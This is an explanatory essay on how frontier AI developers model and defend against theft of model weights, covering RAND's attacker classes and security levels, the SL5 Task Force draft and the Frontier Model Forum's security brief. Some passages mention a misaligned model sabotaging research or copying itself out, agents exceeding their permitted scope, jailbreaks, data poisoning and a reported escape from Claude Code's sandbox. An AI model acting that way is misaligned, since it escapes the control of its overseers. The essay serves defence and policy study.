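# Shared security practice among frontier AI developers

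## What frontier developers protect and what a shared threat model is

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train artificial-intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. They compete with one another and each runs its own security department, but since 2023 they have begun to describe attackers in common terms, recommend defences jointly and exchange warnings. They take most of their ideas from ordinary cybersecurity, including the first step of listing what a company holds that others might want to take, alter or abuse.

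### The assets

Frontier developers' top priority is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, calls them the crown jewels, mainly for economic reasons. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which he might infer from the weights, and processors to run it, at an estimated cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Both models have since been replaced, but the figures show how much more it can cost to train a model than to run a copy.

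Training code and methods would save a rival years of experiments, though the rival would still have to pay to train its own model. They are harder to guard than weights because an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many researchers need to know it. Training data is even less secret, since developers scrape much of it from the public web or buy it from brokers who also sell to others.

An attacker who steals an unreleased model gains a capability that outsiders have not prepared for, possibly before the developer has finished its safeguards. Customer data includes the confidential documents, code and questions that other organisations send to the model. Computing infrastructure is worth stealing for its processing power alone, but access to it also allows tampering. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists model registries, notebooks and training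 pipelines as possible targets for an intruder. From there, the intruder could poison the training data and leave behind a manipulated model. The catalogue also flags agents, AI models that act through tools over many steps, because they commonly hold more permissions than an ordinary user account.

Some of these losses are permanent, because a company cannot recall a copied file. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

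### A threat model for stolen weights

A threat model is a structured statement of what a firm wants to protect, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and what would happen if they did. The firm bases its defences on these entries. The table gives a small example for two imaginary firms that own the same asset but expect different attackers.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Weights of its newest model | Weights of its newest model |
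| Attacker | A criminal group using bought tools | A foreign intelligence service |
| Route | Steal an engineer's password, reach the storage system, copy the file out | Recruit an employee who already has access, or enter through a supplier |
| Consequence | Extortion, or sale of the model to anyone who pays | A foreign state runs the model in secret |
| Defence | Stronger logins, fast repair of known flaws, alarms on large transfers | Everything in Firm A's list, plus staff vetting, very few people with access, interfaces that never release the raw file, isolated networks |

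Firm A's purchases do little against Firm B's attacker, because a recruited employee logs in with a valid password. Firm B therefore has to make the weights difficult to copy even for people it trusts, for example by limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold them and the outside world. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them takes about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, but eighteen and a half days over a link capped at ten megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

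Besides spending money on security, Firm B has to accept slower research, because every restriction on access slows its own researchers. It also cannot simply keep the model offline, because customers expect to reach it at any hour. Even with these precautions, the model may be stolen. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take something like five years to develop and install. This judgment is informed opinion rather than a count of thefts, and it draws heavily on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies.

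Both firms can call themselves secure, and each may be right on its own assumptions, but an outsider cannot tell them apart from that word alone. RAND accepts that companies have good reasons to keep their threat models private, but it argues that one security team's idiosyncratic view can cause damage far beyond the company. A threat model becomes shared when several firms fill in the rows of such a table in the same terms. This makes disagreements about the attacker visible, though the firms may still choose different defences.

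### Three ways to organise the work

A real threat model has hundreds of rows that need to be sorted. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), borrows three schemes for this from cybersecurity.

Sorting by function means listing the jobs a security programme must do whoever the attacker is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its Cybersecurity Framework this way, with five functions at the time of the report: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four: govern, map, measure and manage. To deal with weight theft, a firm using the Cybersecurity Framework would find every copy of the weights, restrict access, watch for large transfers and cut off the intruder. The recover function would help little.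 Sorting by function is useful because good governance and monitoring help even against attacks nobody has seen before, but a firm can struggle to rank the functions or to tell whether they cover the threats it faces.

Security tasks can be sorted by the phase of a model's life. Ee and colleagues propose six phases: planning, data collection, training, evaluation, staged release, and operation. This approach helps firms deal with problems early, when they are easier to fix. But some tasks belong to no single phase. The scheme places limits on access to the weights under training, although the weights need guarding in every later phase too. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks span phases, and give insider security as an example.

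The remaining scheme sorts by what attackers do. Its best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language grounded in real-world observations. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for taking a step, from techniques, which are the ways of taking it. "Credential access" is a tactic, and forging a particular kind of login ticket is a technique. By 2023 the catalogue held 14 tactics and over 300 techniques. Lockheed Martin's older "kill chain" model has seven steps in a fixed order, whereas ATT&CK allows for attackers skipping steps or returning to earlier ones, as they do in practice. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 companies in which 81 per cent used ATT&CK but only 57 per cent found it helpful for spotting gaps in their tools.

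ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. Its July 2026 version has 16 tactics, 14 of which map directly onto ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it. MITRE grades techniques by maturity, as feasible, demonstrated or realised, so defenders can distinguish laboratory results from techniques criminals already use. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, used the catalogue to break down attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identify the techniques attackers most depend on.

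In 2023 Ee and colleagues found that the ATLAS catalogue had little on frontier AI and advised firms to start with functions, where NIST had done most of the groundwork. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents, from a project that began in 2024. The 16 contributors it lists are largely banks, security vendors and other large businesses, and Microsoft is the only leading AI developer among them. Much of the project's material therefore comes from deployers, the organisations that run models for their own staff or customers, and theft from a frontier laboratory is not their main worry.

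### Three families of threat

Ee and colleagues also distinguish attacks on a model from attacks that use a model against other targets. When they wrote, ATLAS mostly covered attacks on models, and they wanted a second catalogue for harmful uses, possibly with restricted access so that people could not use it as a manual. Adding one more category to these two gives three families of threat.

In the first family, outsiders or insiders attack the developer by breaking in or by abusing access the company gave them. The table above lists the defences.

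Misuse is different because the user has the same access as any other customer and doesn't need to break in. He tries to get the model's help with, say, a cyberattack, often by using a jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Secure storage and staff vetting don't prevent this, so the developer has to rely on the model's refusals, monitoring, and closing accounts.

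In the third family, a model acting as an agent goes outside its permitted scope without any human attacker, for instance by reaching a system that its operators never meant it to touch. The relevant defence is containment, the measures that keep a model inside the systems it is allowed to reach. Ee and colleagues treat autonomous systems as a subset of malicious actors, a shortcut that was reasonable in 2023 but seems less so after the incidents of 2026. A catalogue of attackers' habits fits these cases poorly, since nobody set out to attack.

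These categories overlap in places. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on large volumes of a rival's outputs without permission. It collects the outputs through a customer's access and gains part of what it would get by stealing the rival's model.

### Why rivals would agree, and what stops them

The most obvious reason for frontier developers to cooperate is that they face the same attackers. A group that one developer bans can open an account with another the same day. Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents at every stage of cyberattacks, and that fairly unskilled criminals were profiting from AI-generated ransomware.

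Common suppliers are another reason for developers to share a threat model. In the SolarWinds attack, which Ee and colleagues recount, hackers with links to Russia tampered with one software provider's updates and infected 18,000 companies. Frontier developers also buy software and equipment from outside suppliers, and a flaw in a shared product affects every developer that uses it.

One firm's failure can also hurt the rest. Ee and colleagues describe research in which attacks developed on openly available models also worked against ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Distillation spreads harm too. Meserole warns that a distilled copy inherits the original model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once somebody releases it openly. Other companies can't undo that harm by being careful themselves.

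Concerns about secrecy, cost, speed and the law discourage all this. A detailed account of a developer's defences is useful to attackers and competitors. Strong security is expensive, and the firm that pays for it keeps only part of the benefit, since much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. While a firm spends time on isolation and vetting, a rival can work on its next model. Sharing also raises legal concerns. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. A written admission of a weakness may also come out later in a lawsuit.

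Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give some reason to doubt that shared interest is enough. They studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For AI, they expect self-regulation to leave practice uneven, but they also warn that heavy rules could slow innovation and shut out small firms. If they are right, we would expect developers to agree readily on statements, but less often on measures the more expensive those are.

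### The first agreements and four degrees of agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the main industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to identify best practices, support safety research and set up secure ways to share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page, and the forum still had six members in June 2026. Confino (2023), covering the launch for *Fortune*, quoted an observer who thought it was up to policymakers to keep such a body from virtually co-writing lax rules. The FMF has a policy against lobbying. On 21 May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted voluntary commitments announced by the British and South Korean governments. They included all six current FMF members and firms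 such as Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu. The companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased weights, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie protections to a model's capabilities. Four more companies signed later, and twelve developers had published such policies by 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

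The Seoul text names no attacker and no minimum defence, so Firm A and Firm B could both sign it without changing anything. A practitioner at the security company ExtraHop, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* report quotes, called it a "classic case of empty promises". That is a little harsh, since a published promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to. But people often say that the industry "has agreed" on security when they could mean any of four quite different things:

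- **Shared vocabulary.** Firms use the same words for the same attackers, assets and techniques. ATLAS supplies some of those words, and using them obliges nobody to do anything.
- **Recommended practice.** An industry body or research group publishes advice on what firms should do. RAND's 2024 report, for example, tells them to run insider-threat programmes.
- **A firm's own commitment.** A company says publicly that it will do something, as the Seoul signatories did on insider threats.
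- **Checked practice.** Somebody outside the company has examined whether it does so, through an audit, an inspection or a simulated attack.

Frontier developers can agree on a threat before they have fully defended against it, as insider threats show. By mid-2024 the industry had a shared vocabulary for insider threats, a recommendation to guard against them and sixteen signatures on a commitment to do so. But RAND's report of the same year lists insider-threat programmes among eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively put in place.

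## A common scale of attackers and defences

Firms that guard the same asset against different attackers need a way to compare those attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, provides one. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably hold off attackers of the same number, so a company that aims for SL3 is also saying that it does not expect to stop OC4 or OC5 attackers.

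### How RAND built the scale

Eight of RAND's interviewees from frontier AI companies held senior security posts. RAND also consulted six information-security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four AI experts formerly at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists. It used these interviews and published accounts of attacks to compile a list of 38 ways someone could get at model weights. RAND usually required evidence that someone had used a method against a real system, but made exceptions for new, AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

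The 38 routes fall into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords or other credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Another covers weaknesses particular to AI, such as tampered machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical intrusion; attacks through suppliers; and attacks through people, whom an attacker can bribe, blackmail or plant as job candidates. The tools can be cheap; RAND points to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

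RAND then scored every route for every class of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), giving 190 scores in total. Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class could make that step work, not complete the whole theft, against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Experts gave estimates, reviewed the draft scores, objected to some, and debated others in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of routes, and some answered in words or ranges, so RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

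A score describes a single operation, so it understates the danger to a company that many groups want to steal from. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The scores largely determined the level of each defence. If a route scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, the measures against it went into SL3. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them. The lists were then adjusted in further rounds with the experts, by judgement rather than formula.

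The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and about weaker attackers. They disagreed far more about what states can do, especially about side-channel attacks and the use of large numbers of zero-days. Side-channel attacks read secrets from signals that hardware leaks, such as radio emissions, and zero-days are flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that worry governments most.

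### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time, money and prior access behind one operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One broadly capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools |
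| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access as an insider |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on routine work | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority work | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

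The classes describe operations rather than groups, so one intelligence agency can appear in two rows. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, which suggests that even a rich state could not spend a billion dollars on each of many targets.

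For a state, though, the price of an attack is a poor measure of how hard it is to carry out. An exploit for the Chrome browser might cost an outsider $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little.

OC3 awkwardly combines disgruntled employees and criminal gangs, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The measures needed for each only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

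### Five levels of defence

For each level, RAND describes a model system and lists the minimum measures it should have. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

A company gets much of SL1 by buying modern products and using them properly. The cloud provider guards the data centre, employees log in with a second factor as well as a password, and the company installs updates. This stops only the most trivial attackers. SL2 consists mostly of the same sort of work, done thoroughly across the whole company. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, the company logs every sensitive action, outside reviewers test its systems, and qualified staff are always available for an incident. But SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

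At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker already has some access. Fewer people may work with the weights, and only through an interface designed to stop them from copying them. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs an insider-threat programme, plants decoy systems to catch intruders, and pays an elite outside team to attack it with full knowledge of its design. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

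SL4 is much less convenient for researchers. At critical points the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware, so it isolates the storage, limits the output rate in hardware and uses specialised devices for every external connection. It also uses confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. The number of independent layers rises to four. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself and have experience defending against intelligence agencies. The company must also vet investors, since they can influence it.

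RAND's SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight. Except when a model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and even authorised staff may not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The company makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. Engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose a failed system, even when customers are waiting. RAND judged this level out of reach in 2024.

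Strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another, so a developer with SL4 networks but no insider-threat programme has not reached SL3. Extra spending on network security does nothing about a bribed employee, and protecting one copy of the weights well is no use if a second copy is badly guarded.

### An SL3 developer against an OC4 attacker

Suppose a developer has implemented everything on the SL3 list, and a foreign intelligence service assigns an OC4 team to copy the developer's newest weights. The attack below is invented, but its techniques come from RAND's list.

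The team breaks into a researcher's laptop with a zero-day. The developer installs updates quickly, but no update exists for this flaw. The team can then send requests in the researcher's name, but the interface still doesn't release the raw weight file, and a colleague has to approve anything sensitive. The team uses another zero-day to take over the server that runs the interface. There they read the weights out of memory while the model is running, alter the logs, and send the weights out in small pieces that resemble normal traffic.

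| Attacker's step | What SL3 provides | What is missing until SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the interface | Hardened software with little outside code | Specialised hardware for external interfaces |
| Read the weights from memory | Dedicated machines | Confidential computing |
| Alter the logs | Regular checks and automated alarms | Logs with protection in hardware |
| Send the file out | Monitoring that may notice odd traffic | A limit on output rate that software cannot lift |

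The team needed one flaw for the laptop and one for the server. SL3's two layers make the theft harder for a gang that has to buy each zero-day, but RAND requires four layers at SL4, mainly because it expects states to have access to large numbers of zero-days.

The same team could also recruit an employee or plant a listening device. The SL3 developer sweeps its premises for unauthorised equipment and watches for insider threats. It does not yet ban devices near the machines that hold the weights or test its employees' integrity from time to time. It also does not have to simulate thefts of its own weights, which SL4 requires both automatically and manually.

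It is uncertain how much the missing measures would help. A few of RAND's experts thought the SL3 list was enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder OC5. SL4 is meant to stop most routine state operations, but not all of them. No one has published a test of an SL3 system against a real OC4 team, and RAND's interviewees said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

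### Why the scale spread

General frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND worried that this approach would leave AI developers with very different ideas of how much security was enough. Several developers had also begun to publish safety frameworks that lacked concrete plans for security measures, and RAND's lists gave them specific measures to include.

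A single number is also easy for people in different jobs to use. A security engineer can read SL3 as a list of work, an executive can treat it as a budget request, and an official can ask whether it is high enough for a particular model without understanding confidential computing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo uses the scale to criticise Google DeepMind, which he says planned only SL2 for some models that could help cause mass casualties. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has listed Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a short account of the same scale, among its core readings.

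### What a level leaves out

The scale covers theft of weights and very little else. RAND deliberately left out sabotage, misuse by customers, and the theft of training data or source code. Poisoned training data, for example, is not among the 38 attack routes. An attacker who planted a hidden instruction in a model without copying it would do serious damage that the scale doesn't cover. Stricter access control would make both this kind of sabotage and weight theft harder.

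A later RAND report on the theft of methods, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that techniques and design knowledge are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of terabytes for months would let a useful paragraph through at once.

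The attacker classes may also become less useful over time. They are based on people and money, but Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If a model can do the work of several specialists, a team with an OC2 budget could carry out an attack that RAND assigned to OC3. The definitions could stay the same, but the feasibility scores, which described conditions in 2024, would need revision.

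RAND does not certify security levels. It offers its lists for information and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It does not license inspectors or keep a register. A company that announces SL3 may mean that it has installed every listed measure, that it has done something it considers equivalent, or that it hopes to reach that level. RAND supplied the terms and a recommendation, but others have to make the commitments and check that they are met.

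### The SL5 Task Force and its draft standard

Since March 2025 the SL5 Task Force has been trying to make the top level possible by 2028 or 2029. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, which is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number of participants at about 50. By March 2026 the technical track alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. A separate executive track advises on direction.

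That month Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft. They thank Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, along with two former security chiefs, Vijay Bolina of Google DeepMind and Phil Venables of Google Cloud. The list, which was unfinished and implies no endorsement, includes nobody from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. Clinton, Bolina and Venables also advised RAND in 2024. The agreement between the two documents therefore comes partly from the same small group of people, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks.

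The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker but covers more than RAND's report does. Besides weights, it covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, as well as the data going into a model and its outputs. It aims to prevent sabotage and loss of service as well as theft. It also counts a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider, although this version contains no measures specific to that danger.

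They have in mind a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research without people. They argue that such a company gets more and more of a model's value from using it internally, so it can keep the model off the internet. This removes the problem RAND had found hardest, which was protecting a model that customers reach online. But the SL5 network has no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts, so a developer that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to run it somewhere less secure.

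#### An overlay on a government catalogue

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. A control is a numbered requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to approve whatever actions the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues keep the catalogue's text and add guidance below it. For AC-3(2), they say the organisation's choice should emphasise operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys. For actions involving model weights, at least one of the two approvers must belong to the most heavily vetted tier of staff.

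The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and can see at once what is new. The web version, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. Eleven controls cover systems and communications, nine cover the supply chain, five cover the purchase of systems, and five cover the integrity of software and data. The remaining 13 cover access, staff, buildings and similar matters.

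These 43 are far from a complete checklist. The task force plans to build the full version on Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. NIST has also planned voluntary overlays for AI systems in general.

#### Why it starts with buildings, chips and staff

The draft leaves most ordinary controls for later because a company can install many of them quickly. But the most sensitive rooms need to follow the pattern of those where US agencies read intelligence files, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, interlocking doors and no wireless equipment. Adding these features to a finished data centre would be slow and expensive.

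Chips take even longer to improve because the chip maker has to design security in before production starts. AI processors should keep data safe even when an intruder controls the computer around them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. A developer that wants more secure chips in 2028 has to influence the maker's plans years earlier.

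Staff vetting also needs time and lawyers. The task force proposes five tiers, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights, with interviews for the top two and repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. It wants all this ready in advance so that a developer can switch to SL5 within about six months of deciding to, though the task force's page gives a range of three to six months. No developer has tried the switch yet.

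### Three controls in a working day

**Only approved code may touch the weights (CM-7(5)).** The draft requires all code to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before anyone can run it inside the weight enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights. It also forbids interactive coding there, so researchers could no longer run a few lines on a model, look at the result and change the next line, as they often can now. A researcher studying a model's inner workings would have to submit the whole experiment and wait for approval, then do the same for any follow-up code. Work that does not touch the weights directly can continue outside the enclave, in confined environments with fewer checks. The draft predicts that AI systems will write and run many of their experiments there.

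**A physical limit on outgoing data (SC-7(10)).** A hardware device at the edge of the enclave enforces a bandwidth cap like Firm B's, set low enough to slow even an undetected thief. The draft doesn't specify the exact limit. For a two-terabyte model and a delay of one year, it would be about half a megabit per second. That is roughly 10,000 English words a second, which 200 copies of a model would use up by writing 50 words a second each. The draft therefore suggests keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. Researchers debugging a model would then often see a short answer without the text that led to it. The cap works only while the weights are much larger than the useful output.

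**No one enters alone (PE-2(3)).** Only custodians in the highest vetting tier may enter a secure zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a custodian beside them, and the company logs what they do. A repair at three in the morning would require two vetted people on site as well as the technician. Covering one room around the clock with two people takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. Every place from which anyone can reach the SL5 network must also be a secure zone. This may be unintended, but read literally, the rules would require ordinary researchers either to work under escort all day or to get the vetting meant for custodians, which would make a small, trusted group much larger.

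### Whether a company can reach SL5 alone

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an open question, but most of the gaps they identify also suggest that such help would be needed.

Private vetting is the clearest example. An employer can check references and public records, but a government can also use intelligence files and legal powers of investigation that a company lacks. The task force's disclosure form is modelled on the one for US security clearances but uses only sources that a private firm may lawfully consult. The task force also notes that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff. These limits are a serious weakness against an attacker willing to spend years placing a recruit. To involve the government, the task force suggests classified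 contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legislation.

The best network encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. An agency would normally certify a company's secure rooms, but under the draft the company's own security officer does it. The draft asks whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

A developer could install all 43 controls with full government support and still train on poisoned data, because it has to bring in outside data and an attacker can hide harmful content in it. The draft requires developers to quarantine and screen this data, but it acknowledges that current methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attempt.

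Nevo goes furthest towards state involvement. He argues that the market will not pay for SL5, for the familiar reasons of competition and harm that falls on outsiders. His national programme would run for two to three years under the White House, with work for many agencies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would help developers examine their software for weaknesses.
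- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for methods of rewriting unsafe code and proving mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- The Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software.
- CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop staff screening, perhaps with exceptions to employment law like those for nuclear plants.
- The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter with the methods of a hostile state.

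The largest item in Nevo's proposal is a set of government-owned data centres that companies would help run. He would begin with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and later build full-size ones for tens of billions of dollars. Nevo is the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, so his support for the scale does not independently confirm it, but his estimate shows how far the cost of SL5 exceeds a normal security budget.

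### What it would cost in research speed

RAND's experts argued most about measures that would slow research or make cooperation harder. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and harmful to normal work.

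The draft SL5 standard may add a larger burden by making it infeasible to train a model across several sites, as its authors acknowledge. These sites have to exchange large amounts of data, but the standard requires each enclave to fit in one facility and transfers above the data limit to travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative workaround is for each site to train separately and exchange updates once a day on disks carried between them. The authors have asked for evidence on whether long-distance links could be secure enough.

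Nevo and the task force give much the same answer to the complaint about speed. Both want developers to prepare now but accept the restrictions only if a model becomes important enough. Nevo adds that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. This is fair for preparation, although someone still has to pay to shield buildings that may never need it.

It is less convincing about when a developer would switch. The developer would be close to automating its own research, probably with rivals close behind, and would have more to lose from a slow six months than ever before. Nevo's own argument about competition suggests that it would hesitate. He notes that a government could later require or reward the change, but neither he nor the task force says which model would trigger it. RAND's levels describe how strong a defence is but don't specify which models need it. If each developer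 decides alone, the first to switch would be slowed down before its rivals.

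## How security chiefs and their staff write common practices

RAND and the SL5 Task Force wrote their lists from outside the frontier developers, with company security staff as advisers. At the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the developers' own experts supply the content. This should keep the advice realistic, but it also gives each company a chance to keep out rules it would rather not follow. The FMF's *Issue Brief: Foundational Security Practices*, published in July 2024, was a first step towards a security baseline, the minimum set of protections a group expects of its member firms.

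### How the forum drafts a brief

The forum reviews what its member firms have published about their security, then talks to their security experts and tries to work out which approaches they all support. Where possible, it also asks outside specialists for comments. The brief doesn't name the experts or the outside specialists, so readers can't tell how many people took part or what the specialists' comments changed.

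A company publishes the security practices it is comfortable showing to attackers and customers, but not details such as how many people can reach its weights or what sets off its alarms. Those details often separate a strong defence from a weak one, yet they are the least likely to appear in a joint document that starts from published material.

The security experts don't run the forum either. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, each member has one seat on the board, and none of the six directors is a CISO. Several work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The directors may never get involved in the technical advice, but a security engineer who wants a stricter rule does not have the final say over what the forum publishes.

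The forum is also small, with revenue of about $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next. That pays for a secretariat, but not for inspecting six companies of this size. The forum has published less on security than on some other subjects. According to its annual report, the security and cyber groups produced two briefs, including one on how defenders can use AI, while the group on safety frameworks produced four briefs and four longer technical reports. The forum has since added a brief on agents.

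### What the 2024 brief recommends

The brief contains 29 recommendations in six groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security principles | 7 | Several layers of defence, minimum access for each user, two administrators for critical tasks |
| Proactive testing | 6 | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, searches for intruders already inside |
| Protection and distribution of models | 5 | Encrypted weights, backups, rules for outside testers |
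| Insider threats | 5 | Monitoring of user behaviour, labels on sensitive data, staff training |
| Incident response | 2 | Plans for containing an attack and for recovering from it |
| Existing standards | 4 | NIST's frameworks, the ISO 27001 security standard, independent audits |

Most of the security principles limit how far an intruder can get after the first break-in. Under "zero trust", for example, being inside the company's network gives a computer no privileges, and the system keeps checking the user and the device. Segmentation divides the network into zones, so an attacker who takes over an office laptop still has to break into the zone that holds the model weights.

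Proactive testing includes reviews before a system goes into use and after any major change. The forum also suggests bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The Stack reports that one outside researcher, Elad Beber, found bugs in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that let him read sensitive files and escape its restricted environment. A compromise assessment is a search for traces of intruders, which is needed because fixing a flaw doesn't remove someone who has already used it.

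For weights, the forum recommends strong encryption in storage and in transit, so that a thief who takes a disk or a backup gets only scrambled data. The protection ends when the model runs, because an ordinary processor needs the unencrypted weights. RAND recommends confidential computing to address this, but the forum left it out. The forum's advice to keep backups is also in tension with RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights, since every backup is one more copy to guard. Other items in this group cover companies that distribute or test a developer's model, whose systems the developer has to bring under its security rules by contract.

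The insider-threat group covers access limits, accurate records of who can enter which system, monitoring, labelling and training. It doesn't cover vetting people before they get access, although RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want it for the most sensitive work. The two equally brief items on incident response are to have a plan and to test it regularly.

Finally, the forum points to existing standards. It suggests that firms borrow from rules written for other purposes, such as European privacy law and American health-data law, and use audits to find gaps. One publication it names, NIST's SP 800-218A, deals specifically with generative AI and powerful general-purpose models.

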